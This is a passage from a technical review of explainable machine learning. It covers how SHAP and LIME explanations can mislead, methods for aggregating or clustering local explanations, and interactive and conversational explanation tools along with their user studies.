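Amoukou and Brunel (2026) raise a more serious problem in *Regional Explanations*. They prove that when a model uses different formulas for different groups, SHAP can give credit to a feature that isn't in the formula for the case being explained. This can happen even if the features are independent and the calculation is exact.

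Suppose a lender scores employees only on income and self-employed people only on savings. Half of the applicants are in each group, and both scores average zero. An employee has an income worth 10 points and savings that would be worth 20 points to a self-employed person. The employee's score is 10, and no change in their savings could alter it. Yet the SHAP value for savings is +5, because SHAP averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features can be revealed. In half of the orders, savings are revealed before employment status, when there is still a 50% chance that the 20 points will count, so they add 10 points. In the other half, they add nothing.

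The full decomposition avoids this mistake. It gives savings a main effect of +10 and an interaction with employment status of −10. These add up to zero, which shows that savings made no difference to this employee's score. SHAP gives half of that interaction to employment status, so only part of the main effect cancels out.

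## Summarising many local explanations, and explaining groups of cases

Someone with SHAP values or LIME explanations for thousands of cases cannot read them all, but can average them, pick out a few typical ones, merge similar ones or sort them into clusters. All of these summaries lose some detail, and a single summary can be badly misleading if the model treats different kinds of case differently. It is then often better to explain each group of cases separately.

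### Averaging SHAP values

The simplest summary is the average of each feature's SHAP values over the dataset. Suppose a feature adds 5 points to half of all scores and subtracts 5 from the rest. Its average contribution is 0, the same as for a feature the model doesn't use. Averaging the absolute values gives 5, which shows that the feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers a particular score.

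The average size also hides how unevenly a feature affects people. A feature that adds 15 points to one score in six and subtracts 3 from the others has the same average effect, 0, and the same average size, 5. An auditor looking for large effects on a minority would want to know which of the two features the model contains. A chart with a dot for every case would show the difference, but a model with hundreds of features would need hundreds of rows of dots.

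People also use these averages to decide which features to drop from a model. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this is unsafe, because a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every case in the data even though the model depends on it. This can happen because interventional SHAP runs the model on impossible combinations of feature values, and the model's outputs for those combinations can cancel out a real effect.

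For example, suppose a quarter of a lender's applicants have a temporary job, a quarter have a permanent job, and half have no job and so no contract. The model adds these points:

| Contract | Employed | Not employed |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | −10 | +30 (never occurs) |
| Permanent | +10 | −30 (never occurs) |
| None | 0 (never occurs) | 0 |

Among employed applicants, the type of contract changes the score by 20 points. For someone with a permanent job, if SHAP includes the contract first, the expected score goes from 0 to −10, the average of +10 and −30. If it includes employment first, the expected score stays at 0, and the contract then raises it to +10. The SHAP value for the contract is the average of −10 and +10, which is zero. It is also zero for every other real applicant, so SHAP attributes the whole score to employment.

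Bhattacharjee and colleagues remedy this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. The shuffled data include unemployed people with permanent contracts, for whom the contract has a SHAP value of −20, so it no longer looks irrelevant. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model's output does not depend on that feature. They prove a similar result for small average SHAP values, which holds for KernelSHAP, an approximation, even when it estimates the true SHAP values poorly. Shuffling is a good way to check whether a feature is safe to drop, but it is less suitable for describing how a model treats real applicants, because many of the shuffled applicants could not exist.

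### Rankings that disagree

There are many ways to reduce a feature's SHAP values to one number, and they can rank the features differently. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compared four:

- the average size of the SHAP values, which is the default in the SHAP software
- the range from the lowest value to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
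- the share of cases in which the feature is among the three with the largest SHAP values

They applied these to a model that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average size but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain had a larger average size than hours worked per week (0.73 compared with 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, while hours worked was for 34%. Which of the two is more important depends on whether the reader cares more about the average size of a feature's effect or how often the feature is among the most influential.

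Okeson and colleagues had first interviewed ten developers who regularly used explanation software. All ten ranked features by the average size of their effects at some point in their work, although some knew that this could hide rare but large effects. In a second study, seven of them each spent about an hour with either the census model or a model of the risk of death. They saw only the usual ranking at first, then all four rankings. They described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-expert and how they would start debugging it.

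Five of the seven participants looked for features on which the rankings disagreed. One of them traced the high rank of capital gain to outliers. Three looked for features that ranked highly in all the rankings, and became more confident that those features mattered. The share-of-cases ranking led one participant to look more closely at diastolic blood pressure. Some patients had a recorded value below 20, which is implausibly low and was probably a missing or mistyped entry.

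The participants also became less sure that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, since they thought the usual ranking made people overconfident. But they did not measure whether anyone's understanding became more accurate, and some of the uncertainty may just have been confusion. One participant was "not sure which one to trust". Several worried about the time needed to compare four rankings. Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of the new insights may have come from spending longer with the same model.

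All four rankings are correct summaries of the same SHAP values, so their disagreement is not in itself evidence that any of them is wrong. Treating one of them as *the* measure of a feature's importance is a mistake.

### Representative cases and merged rules

Another way to summarise local explanations is to show a few of them in full. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed this for LIME and called it submodular pick. The user sets how many explanations they have time to read, and the method chooses cases that together cover as many important features as possible. It measures a feature's importance by adding up the sizes of its weights over all cases. For text, it then takes the square root of that sum.

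Suppose LIME gives three applicants weights of these sizes:

| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The totals are 9, 9 and 4, so the importance scores are 3, 3 and 2. For a user with time for two explanations, A and C are a better choice than A and B, because A and C cover all three features, for a total of 8, while A and B cover the same two features, for a total of 6. The program picks cases one at a time, always adding the one that contributes most. This is fast, and the total is always at least 63% of the best possible.

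The user sees real explanations, with their signs, instead of an average, but the program ignores the signs when it chooses which explanations to show. If income counts in favour of A and against B, the program treats income as covered once it has picked either of them, so the user may never learn that income can work both ways.

Rules can be merged instead. GLocalX, a method by Setzu and colleagues, builds a global explanation by repeatedly combining similar local ones, according to Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek (2023), in *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer*. The danger is that a merged rule can be wrong even if the original rules were right. Take the original loan score, with a lender who refuses everyone below 45. Two correct local rules are:

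- Refuse anyone who earns 45 thousand or less and has missed at least three payments.
- Refuse anyone who earns 35 thousand or less and has missed at least one payment.

Merging the rules by keeping the looser condition from each would give an inaccurate summary of the model. The merged rule would refuse anyone who earns 45 thousand or less and has missed at least one payment, but an applicant who earns 45 thousand and has missed one payment scores 60 and gets the loan. Any program that merges rules therefore has to check the result against the model's predictions, and accept a longer list of rules where a shorter one would be inaccurate.

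### Clustering explanations

If there are too many local explanations to read and too much variety to average, a program can sort them into groups. Chan, Nonato and colleagues (2020), in *MELODY*, group the cases and the features at the same time. They start from a table with a row for each case, a column for each feature and the size of each attribution in the cells. Every row and column begins as its own group. The program then merges groups as long as this lowers the total cost:

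cost = β_R × (number of case groups) + β_C × (number of feature groups) + information lost

The user sets the two penalties, β_R and β_C. Higher penalties give fewer groups and a cruder summary. To measure the information lost, the program rebuilds the table from the groups and compares it with the original. Chan and colleagues give a small example, shown here as percentages of all the attribution in the table:

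| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Case 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The natural summary is that cases 1 and 2 depend on features 1 and 2, while cases 3 and 4 depend on features 3 and 4. This summary loses nothing for the first two cases. For case 4, the rebuilt table has 6.7 for feature 3 and 13.3 for feature 4, so a third of the explanation goes to feature 3, which played no part in the original explanation.

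For a model that identifies bird species, MELODY summarised the explanations of 11,788 photographs by sorting the photographs into 37 groups and the 1,330 visual features used in the explanations into 49. Comparing every possible merger of groups took 21 minutes for this dataset and more than seven hours for a set of customer complaints. Comparing only groups that were already similar took 13 seconds and 9 seconds respectively. Chan and colleagues tested speed and information loss but left a user study for later, so it is unclear whether people understand a model better after reading a summary with 37 groups.

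*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) lets users correct the groups it finds. It compresses each case's list of attributions into a few numbers and then clusters the cases by those numbers. The user sees a map with a dot for each case and charts of each group's average attributions, and can split off or combine groups.

A credit expert tried it on a neural network trained on 6,600 applications. The model's predictions depended mainly on recent credit inquiries for some groups of applicants, and on the age of their accounts or records of late payment for others. The expert then replaced the most useful features with random numbers and retrained the model. For about two-thirds of the applicants, no feature had a substantial attribution, which suggested that the model had no consistent basis for those decisions. Averaging the attributions over all applicants could have hidden this.

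In interviews, five data scientists said comparing groups gave them new ideas about what might be wrong with the model or the explanations. Most were sceptical of the map, and one found it "quite abstract" because the position of a dot had no direct meaning. Chan and colleagues did not test whether the participants' ideas about the model were right.

### Effects that cancel out across groups

Consider a model that predicts x1 when x2 is positive and −x1 otherwise, where x2 is independent of x1 and positive half the time. If we set x1 to 4 in every case, half the predictions are +4 and half are −4, so they average 0. The average is also 0 at every other value of x1, so the partial dependence curve for x1 is flat.

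If we split the cases by whether x2 is positive, we get two straight lines, with slopes of +1 and −1. Each line describes its group exactly.

With a real model, nobody knows in advance where to split. One way to find a split is to draw a curve for each case, showing how its prediction would change with x1, and choose the split that makes the curves in each part as similar as possible. In this example every curve has a slope of +1 or −1, and splitting at x2 = 0 separates the two kinds perfectly. REPID uses this approach to build a decision tree.

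Clustering the SHAP values would not find this split. If x1 is zero on average, each feature's SHAP value is half the prediction. A case with x1 = 4 and a positive x2 has a prediction of 4 and SHAP values of 2 and 2. So does a case with x1 = −4 and a negative x2. Clustering would put these two cases together, although raising x1 would raise the first prediction and lower the second.

### Groups that people choose

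Sometimes the purpose of an explanation makes the right groups obvious. Cavus and colleagues study a model, trained on 315,430 football shots, that estimates the chance that a shot will score. A coach has little use for an explanation of one shot or of all of them, so the researchers combine SHAP values and curves across the shots of a single team or player. They call these explanations "glocal", a word borrowed from Setzu and colleagues, who introduced it with GLocalX.

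For the Italian club Napoli, the distance and angle of shots lowered the average predicted chance of a goal in the 2021/22 season and raised it in 2022/23, when the club won the league. This suggests that the team had started to shoot from better positions.

The results for individual players are harder to interpret. Cavus and colleagues draw a curve for each of five young players, showing how the predicted chance of a goal changes with distance, and conclude that some have more scoring potential than others. But none of the model's seven features describes the player's skill, so two players who took the same shot in the same situation would get the same prediction. The curves can differ only because the players took different kinds of shots, such as more headers or more shots after a rebound. Each curve is also based on 36 shots or fewer.

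### Groups that a program finds

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, presented a method for finding groups, which they call cohorts, at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. It works as follows:

1. Pick a few cases at random as centres, and assign every other case to the nearest one.
2. Calculate the local explanations again, using only the cases in the same group for comparison.
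3. Average the explanations in each group.
4. Add or remove centres to make the explanations within each group more alike.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the groups stop improving, then start again from new random centres and keep the best result.

The second step deals with a common objection to summaries, that they inherit the errors of the local method. Take the lender who scores employees only on income and self-employed people only on savings. Suppose each employee's income adds or subtracts 10 points, and their savings would add or subtract 20 if they were self-employed. Ordinary SHAP values have an average size of 7.5 for income and 5 for savings among employees, even though savings affect no employee's score. Averaging over thousands of employees would not help, because it reduces random errors, such as those from LIME's sampling, but not an error that the method makes every time. Comparing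 employees only with other employees gives the correct averages, 10 and 0.

Summaries of SHAP values over a group should average their absolute values when the baseline is the group's average prediction. Each case's SHAP values add up to the difference between its prediction and that baseline, so the features' signed averages over the group must add up to zero.

CohEx always produces groups that do not overlap, and it always stops eventually, but it may not find the best groups or even settle on stable ones. Meng and colleagues compared it with three other methods on a model of bicycle rentals, using about four groups each time. The other methods were VINE, which groups cases purely by their explanations; single-pass clustering, which is CohEx without the recalculation; and a version of REPID that they modified to use SHAP values.

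| Method | Variation within groups | Change when the model changes elsewhere | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |
| Single-pass clustering | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID (modified) | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |

Lower numbers are better in the first two columns. The second column measures how much a group's explanation changes if the model starts to behave randomly outside that group. Ideally, the explanation shouldn't change. CohEx did much better than the others on this measure. Its lead in the first column is less impressive, because cases usually differ less from their own group's average than from the overall average, so recalculated SHAP values tend to be smaller and vary less.

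The last column supports the objection that the results depend on how the groups are chosen. A score of 100% means that the groups were the same on every run, and 0% means that they agreed no more than they would by chance. With CohEx, two people analysing the same model could easily get different groups. CohEx's explanations for a fixed group are stable, so the method may work best if a person checks the proposed groups and then keeps them. A lender who wants to give applicants consistent reasons might prefer a tree-based method like REPID, whose groups also come with a simple description, such as "working days above 20 degrees".

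Amoukou and Brunel group cases by how much each feature improves the prediction. Their method, R-LOCO, trains one model with all the features and, for each feature, another model without it. For every case, it records how much worse the prediction gets without each feature. It then clusters cases with similar records and averages the records in each group. A new case gets the averages of the closest group.

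They prove that if all the cases in a group follow the same linear formula, the results depend only on that formula. The feature that decides which formula applies is an exception, because leaving it out mixes the formulas. In the lender example, savings would get no credit in a group of only employees. If a few self-employed people end up in the group, the error grows in proportion to their share. They do not prove that the clustering will find such groups.

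In tests on artificial models that switch between formulas, Amoukou and Brunel checked how many of the features each method ranked highest were really in the formula for the case:

| Method | Linear formulas | Curved formulas | Formulas with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with ideal groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| One ranking for all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
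| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much the results depend on the grouping, especially when features interact. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because SHAP correctly gives an average income a value near zero and the comparison counts this as a mistake.

R-LOCO also did well on two real datasets, where the researchers blanked out the features each method ranked highest. On diabetes data, predictions worsened most when they blanked out R-LOCO's choices. On California housing data, R-LOCO did best for the top three features, and another method that also forms regions did slightly better after that. But R-LOCO gives everyone in a group the same numbers, without signs, so an applicant cannot learn from them whether their income helped or hurt them.

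It also fails on the model that switches between x1 and −x1, as Amoukou and Brunel point out. If x1 is zero on average, the best guess is always 0 when either feature is left out, so both features look equally useful whatever the sign of x2. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also recording whether the prediction rises or falls when a feature is left out, but this does not solve the problem if x1 can be negative. The model predicts 4 both when x1 = 4 and x2 is positive and when x1 = −4 and x2 is negative. In both cases the prediction falls to 0 when either feature is left out, so their records are identical. To tell them apart, a program needs information about how the prediction changes with x1, or at least the value of x1.

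### Giving image features a shared meaning

All of these methods assume that a feature means the same thing in every case. This assumption fails for photographs, where the same pixel can show different things in different images, so researchers must describe the images in shared terms before they can summarise the explanations.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, use concepts such as "striped" or "red". A user supplies example images of a concept, and a simple classifier learns to separate them from other images by the activity they cause inside the neural network. This gives a direction in the network's internal space that corresponds to "more striped". Schrouff and colleagues combine it with integrated gradients, a local method that moves gradually from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real image and adds up the effect of each input along the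 way. Their version measures the effect of a concept instead of a pixel:

contribution = (movement along the concept's direction) × (average slope of the output in that direction)

A concept's contribution to the prediction for one image is a local explanation, and averaging it over many images gives a global one. An earlier global method, TCAV, only counts how often a concept pushes the prediction up, so a tiny push counts as much as a large one. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with colours that were irrelevant to the answer. TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the network's three layers. The new method did not, because it takes the size of the effect into account.

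The averages keep their signs, however, so the effects of a concept that raises some predictions and lowers others can still cancel out. The results also depend on the choice of baseline, and the contributions of different concepts need not add up to the prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes that Schrouff and colleagues' approach does not show where in the image a concept appears, which its own method, Concept Relevance Propagation, addresses.

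Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, start instead from a heat map of the pixels that influenced a prediction. They use a second model to divide the image into named parts, such as "eyes", "mane" and "hooves", average the heat map's values within each part, and then compare the parts across many images. Clustering the heat maps directly would tend to group them by position, so images with the same watermark in different corners would end up in different groups.

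To test this, they trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and added watermarks to some of the zebra images. The watermark stood out clearly in the tables when at least 15% of the zebra training images had one. Accuracy was a much less sensitive warning. Even when 25% of those training images had a watermark, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without watermarks.

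Averaging over all images can still hide a rare shortcut. In one of Hinns and Martens's tables, the watermark has an average heat of 0.0135 and the mane 0.0051. Suppose the mane is visible in every image but the watermark in only a fifth of them. Counting the watermark's heat as zero in the other images would lower its average to 0.0027, below the mane's. Hinns and Martens therefore also report averages over only the images in which a part appears.

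A more serious limit is that the second model looked for 12 named parts, and the researchers had put "watermark" on the list. The experiment shows that the method can confirm a suspected shortcut. Someone who had not thought of watermarks might have missed the shortcut, unless they let the second model choose the parts itself and it happened to pick out watermarks.

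## Interactive tools that show both kinds of explanation

Anyone who reads only a summary of many explanations has to accept whatever details it leaves out. With an interactive tool, they can look at the overall pattern and then check it against single cases. Tools combine local and global explanations in four main ways:

- Linked views show both kinds at once, and selecting a case in one display highlights it in the others.
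- Some tools lead the user from an overview of the model to single cases, or from a case to the overview.
- A tool can offer a sequence of explanations, each answering a question that the last one raised.
- In a conversation, the user asks a question in ordinary words and the software picks an explanation to answer it.

(The clustering tools MELODY and SUBPLEX start from groups of cases instead.)

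### Gamut

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, present a visual tool for exploring generalized additive models. They began by asking nine machine-learning experts, four researchers and five practitioners, what a user should be able to ask a model. From the interviews and earlier research they drew up six capabilities, which they illustrate with a model of house prices:

| Capability | Example question |
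|---|---|
| Local explanation | Which features contributed to this house's predicted price of $250,000? |
| Comparison of cases | What distinguishes these five houses and their prices? |
| Counterfactuals | How would the price change if the house had an extra bedroom? |
| Nearest neighbours | Which other houses have similar features or prices? |
| Regions of error | Can I trust a prediction of $400,000 for a new house if the model learned mostly from older, cheaper ones? |
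| Feature importance | Does it make sense that size, age and location matter most? |

The first four questions start from particular houses, and the last two are about the model as a whole. None of the questions is about how a feature affects prices in general, although Gamut's largest display shows this.

The tool has three linked views:

- The Shape Curve View has a line chart for each feature. The chart for a house's quality, for example, shows that a rating of 9 adds $50,000 to the price. A histogram below each chart shows how many houses have each value.
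- The Instance Explanation View explains one house with a waterfall chart, which starts from the average price and adds or subtracts each feature's contribution until it reaches the prediction.
- The Interactive Table lists all the houses with their features and their actual and predicted prices.

When a user selects a house, a dot appears on every curve at that house's value for the feature. Moving the mouse along a curve shows what the model would predict if the house had a different value for that feature. Pointing at another house in the table adds its dots to the curves and draws a second waterfall chart, with the features in the same order as in the first.

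Hohman and colleagues use these views to compare two houses whose predicted prices, $190,606 and $188,620, are nearly the same for different reasons. The first house has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295, and the second has a rating of 6, which subtracts $14,340. Quality alone puts the first house $36,635 ahead. Since the predictions differ by only $1,986, the second house's other features must add $34,649 more to its prediction than the first's do.

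The two waterfall charts are enough to show this. The curve for quality also shows that the same difference applies to every house, because the model is additive. It shows how much of the $36,635 comes from going from 6 to 7 and how much from 7 to 8.

### Did Gamut's users need both kinds?

Hohman and colleagues tested Gamut with 12 data scientists at Microsoft, half of whom had only a year's experience of machine learning. Each session lasted 90 minutes. After a tutorial, participants chose two models to explore, such as one of house prices and one of heart disease. For each model, they spent five minutes coming up with their own hypotheses, then used Gamut to answer about ten set questions while thinking aloud.

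All 12 participants used both local and global explanations and often moved between them. Novices leaned towards local explanations, more expert participants used global ones more often, and the most expert moved freely between the two. One participant learned something about the whole model from a local explanation, a waterfall chart. The many small contributions at the end of the chart sometimes added up to a sizeable part of the prediction, so looking only at the top features was not enough.

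Hohman and colleagues conclude that local and global explanations are complementary, but their study gives only limited support for this. They wrote the set questions to exercise the tool's capabilities, and ordered them so that neighbouring questions tested different capabilities. People asked about both single houses and the whole model will probably use both kinds of display, even if they wouldn't in their own work. Participants also managed to answer their own questions, which is better evidence, but Hohman and colleagues do not report how many of those questions required both kinds.

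The study also had no comparison group. Testing whether having both kinds of explanation helps would have required giving some people only the curves and others only the waterfall charts. The pattern by level of expertise is an impression from 12 people, without counts.

In an additive model, the height of a house's dot on a curve equals the corresponding step in its waterfall chart, so both views show the same contributions, arranged by feature in one and by case in the other. The study suggests that data scientists find both arrangements useful, but it cannot show how they would cope with a model whose features interact, where the two kinds of explanation can appear to disagree.

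Some participants at first thought a waterfall chart described the whole model. Hohman and colleagues judged that by the end everyone understood how the views were related, but someone who opened the tool without a tutorial or a researcher in the room might not. Participants were also eager to find reasons for what an explanation showed before asking whether it was correct.

### From one case to the whole model

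Gamut leaves users to decide where to look next. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, propose rules for which explanation can usefully follow which. They classify explanations by what they describe and by the form they take:

| | One case | The whole model | The data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | SHAP values | Permutation importance | Correlations between features |
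| Profile | A curve for one case | Partial dependence | Scatter plot |

The curve for one case shows how the prediction for that case would change if one feature changed. Averaging these curves over all cases gives the partial dependence curve, so a user can compare the curve for one case with the average curve. A third form shows distributions, for example as histograms.

The rules form a formal grammar that defines which sequences of explanations are allowed, just as a programming language's grammar defines which sequences of symbols are allowed. After seeing the SHAP values for one prediction, a user can pick a feature and view its curve for that case, or view the importance of features in the whole model. From the curve, they can go to a histogram of the feature or to its partial dependence.

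Baniecki and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that estimates the value of football players. Its estimate for Cristiano Ronaldo is €38 million. SHAP values show that age is the only feature that lowers this estimate. A curve of Ronaldo's estimated value against age shows a more than threefold difference between the youngest and oldest ages. A histogram shows that most players in the data are younger than he is, so the model may be less reliable for players his age. Partial dependence shows that age also lowers the estimates for other players, by a factor of about five. The last two steps compare this with the original data and rank the features for all players.

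The free software modelStudio calculates explanations in advance and puts them in a web page with several panels. Users pick a case and a feature from menus. The software does not interpret users' questions, so they must still recognise whether they need a local or a global explanation.

Baniecki and colleagues later tested a sequence of explanations with 30 people, mostly students of data science. The participants audited a model that predicts acute kidney injury in patients with COVID-19. For each of 12 patients, they judged whether the prediction was right, and half of the predictions were wrong. They answered three times, with more explanations each time:

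| Explanations shown | Correct answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| List of feature contributions | 52.2% | 23.1% |
| The same, plus the patient's curve for the top feature | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus SHAP values and a second curve | 65.8% | 35.3% |

Part of the improvement came from a drop in the share of "I don't know" answers, which counted as incorrect, from 12.8% to 5.2%. Accuracy also rose among those who gave an answer, from about 60% to 69%.

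This experiment does not test whether people need both local and global explanations, because the global ones (permutation importance and partial dependence plots) were available throughout and only local ones were added. In 19.2% of cases, participants said that comparing local with global explanations had influenced them most. Participants also all saw the explanations in the same order, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the same patient for longer.

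Adding explanations sometimes reduced accuracy. For one patient, accuracy rose from 10% to 53% with the first curve, then fell to 33% with the final set of explanations.

### From the whole model to one case

Lopes, Soares and colleagues (2025) designed Explain-ML, presented in *A Human-Centered Multiperspective and Interactive Visual Tool For Explainable Machine Learning*, for people who already know some machine learning. The tool starts from the whole model. Its five tabs show the model's accuracy, the number of cases in each class, the importance of each feature, the explanation of a single case, and the errors for each class.

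Users can also act on what they find. The version that Lopes and colleagues tested sorts texts with a random forest. If a user thinks the model relies on an irrelevant word, they can remove the word, retrain the model and compare the results.

One example uses web pages from university computer science departments. "Computer" and "science" were among the most important words in the whole model and in the explanations of two pages about faculty members. Removing these words made the model slightly less accurate, and the new model misclassified a student's page that the old one had classified correctly. The removal had seemed reasonable because such words could appear on almost any page of the site.

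Retraining is a useful check on a plan to improve the model, but a weak check on an explanation's faithfulness. The new model can learn to use other words instead, so unchanged accuracy does not mean that the old model ignored the removed words.

In October 2019, six computer science researchers tried the tool, and all of them said they would use it. They differed in which parts they liked most and in how they chose to improve the same model. Some of their changes made it worse. One participant removed an important word and saw the model's performance drop, but felt more confident in the new model because the remaining words made more sense. A sensible-looking explanation can therefore make a worse model more appealing. With six participants and no comparison group, the study does not show whether the five tabs led to better decisions than one or two would have.

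### Showing whether a case is typical

Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* describes SHAPRap, a tool for people without technical training. It puts users in the position of a private lender who sees loan requests and a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The tool shows the requests in a table like a spreadsheet and colours each cell by its SHAP value, red if it raises the estimated risk and green if it lowers it.

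Most tools show a curve or a ranking above or beside a local explanation. SHAPRap instead has a box plot for every value of every feature, showing the range of SHAP values that the feature value received in past predictions. The box is narrow if the value nearly always has the same effect and wide if its effect depends on other features.

In the loan score with an interaction between income and missed payments, three missed payments have a SHAP value of −10 for an applicant who earns 30 thousand, −25 for one who earns 45 thousand and −40 for one who earns 60 thousand. The box for "three missed payments" would therefore be wide. In the original score, without the interaction, it would be a line at −20. A user could tell from the width of the box whether one applicant's explanation was a good guide to the others.

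An orange circle marks any SHAP value far outside the usual range, as a warning not to generalise from it. But no circle appears if a feature value adds 5 points for half the applicants and subtracts 5 for the rest, because neither effect is rare. Users have to notice that variation themselves from the width of the box.

Chromik tested SHAPRap with 16 people, only six of whom knew how to read a box plot. The participants explored the tool for 10 to 15 minutes, rated their own understanding, and then used the box plots to predict the model's output for six loan requests. Eleven thought they understood at least which features mattered most, but only six of those 11 scored above the average for random guessing. Six of all 16 participants scored below that average.

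Several people valued the short texts that explained the charts, and one suggested adding a summary of each request and of the whole model. The results show that lay users can misjudge how well they understand a model even when they see both kinds of explanation with accompanying text. Because there was no comparison group, the results do not show whether either kind helped.

### Asking questions in ordinary language

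Conversational tools are designed so that users don't have to choose among charts. An early example is TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. A language model translates the user's question into a short program, and the system then runs the program and puts the results in a reply.

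The program sets the scope of an explanation with a filter. Filtering to patient number 49 gives a local explanation, filtering to patients over 30 gives a group explanation, and using no filter gives a global one. The system keeps the last filter, so a user who has asked about patients over 30 can then ask which features matter most "for these people".

TalkToModel tries to ensure faithfulness by running many explanations and using the ones that match the model most accurately. This does not help if the system misunderstands the question. In tests on three datasets, the best translator turned between 64% and 77% of questions into exactly the right program. For questions with a structure not seen in training, the figures were between 24% and 51%. Some of the inexact programs may still have given the right answer, and the language models of the time were weak by today's standards.

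Since the translator could only produce valid programs, a mistake could lead to a fluent, accurate answer to a different question. For example, leaving out the filter would turn a question about older patients into one about all patients. The replies reduce this risk by repeating the filter, as in "on data with age greater than 30", so an attentive user can spot the mistake.

Slack and colleagues asked healthcare workers and graduate students in machine learning to answer questions with both TalkToModel and a dashboard. More than 80% of each group found the conversation easier, and the researchers report that participants also used it more effectively. Both tools could answer questions about single patients and about the whole model, so the comparison supports conversation as a way to get explanations but doesn't show that users benefit from having both kinds.

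### Language models that write explanations

Many newer systems use a language model to put explanations into words. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), one language model writes a text from a table of SHAP values, then revises it in response to comments on its faithfulness and coherence. The explanation is always local, although the table also lists each feature's average, which gives the language model a little context from the rest of the data.

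Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, adapt the text to its audience. Their system, XstrAI, explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. It stores the prediction and its SHAP values in a fixed record, which all three audiences' texts must follow. One language model plans the text, another writes it, and a third reviews it. The reviewer checks five things:

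- The text contains only facts from the record.
- It keeps the direction and relative size of each SHAP value.
- It describes the model's behaviour and doesn't present it as a diagnosis or a cause.
- It gives no medical advice.
- Its style suits the audience.

If the text fails review, the system revises it up to twice. In one case, the reviewer found that a patient's text listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a high predicted risk of stroke, when both had lowered the prediction.

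XstrAI adapts the wording and emphasis of an explanation to its audience, but not whether the explanation is local or global. A data scientist gets a longer and more technical account of one prediction, even though data scientists are among the people most likely to ask how the model behaves in general.

The checks worked less well for patients. Musicco and colleagues had a separate language model read the finished texts and work out whether each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. Its answers matched the SHAP values every time for texts written for clinicians and data scientists, but only 70% of the time for texts written for patients. Patient texts written from a single prompt, without planning or review, matched 99% of the time. XstrAI leaves out feature values for patients, which may have made the texts vaguer. It also moves features that patients can change, such as body mass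 index, closer to the top, so the order doesn't reliably show importance.

Fifteen people, five from each of three audiences, rated the texts. The patient group, who had no medical or technical background, gave them 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable but 3.0 for increasing trust. These ratings are opinions, and the study did not test what people had understood.

XstrAI checks the text against the SHAP values but does not check the SHAP values against the model. In the case described earlier, a feature had a SHAP value of zero even though changing it would have changed the prediction. A text saying that this feature contributed nothing would match its SHAP value, but could still lead a reader to think that the model did not use it.

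### Correcting conclusions that go too far

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) study what happens when an explanation doesn't contain what people want to know. They interviewed nine people about a model that decides credit card limits and showed them three local explanations: SHAP values, changes that would have led to a different decision, and curves for one applicant.

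The participants usually understood what the explanations showed. When they needed information that the explanations did not show, they often made plausible assumptions without realising they were guessing. For example, some took the shape of a curve as evidence of the feature's importance.

The researchers then gave them more explanations, first in a dashboard and then through a chatbot that picked a suitable explanation for each question. Neither reliably corrected the mistakes. Offering both kinds of explanation may therefore not be enough, because someone who has already drawn a general conclusion from a single case may see no reason to question it.

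Explanation Navigator is an improved version of the chatbot. When a question goes beyond the current explanation, the chatbot first tells the user what that explanation covers and why it does not support their conclusion. Then it provides an explanation that can answer the question. In an online study with 316 participants, Explanation Navigator made people significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions drawn from SHAP values and from curves for one applicant.

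In the original chatbot, a language model interprets the user's question and selects from a fixed list of explanation methods. Ordinary code then runs the selected method on the predictive model, so the language model does not have to make up any numbers. The language model can still choose the wrong method, and the method can misrepresent how the predictive model works.

### Unsolved design problems

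It is still unclear how best to show users an explanation's scope. A label such as "this applicant only" might have prevented the early confusion in Gamut, but it would not tell users whether other applicants get similar explanations. SHAPRap's box plots provide that information, but many people cannot read them. Explanation Navigator can explain the limits in words, but a user who is sure of a wrong conclusion may never ask the question that would reveal the mistake.

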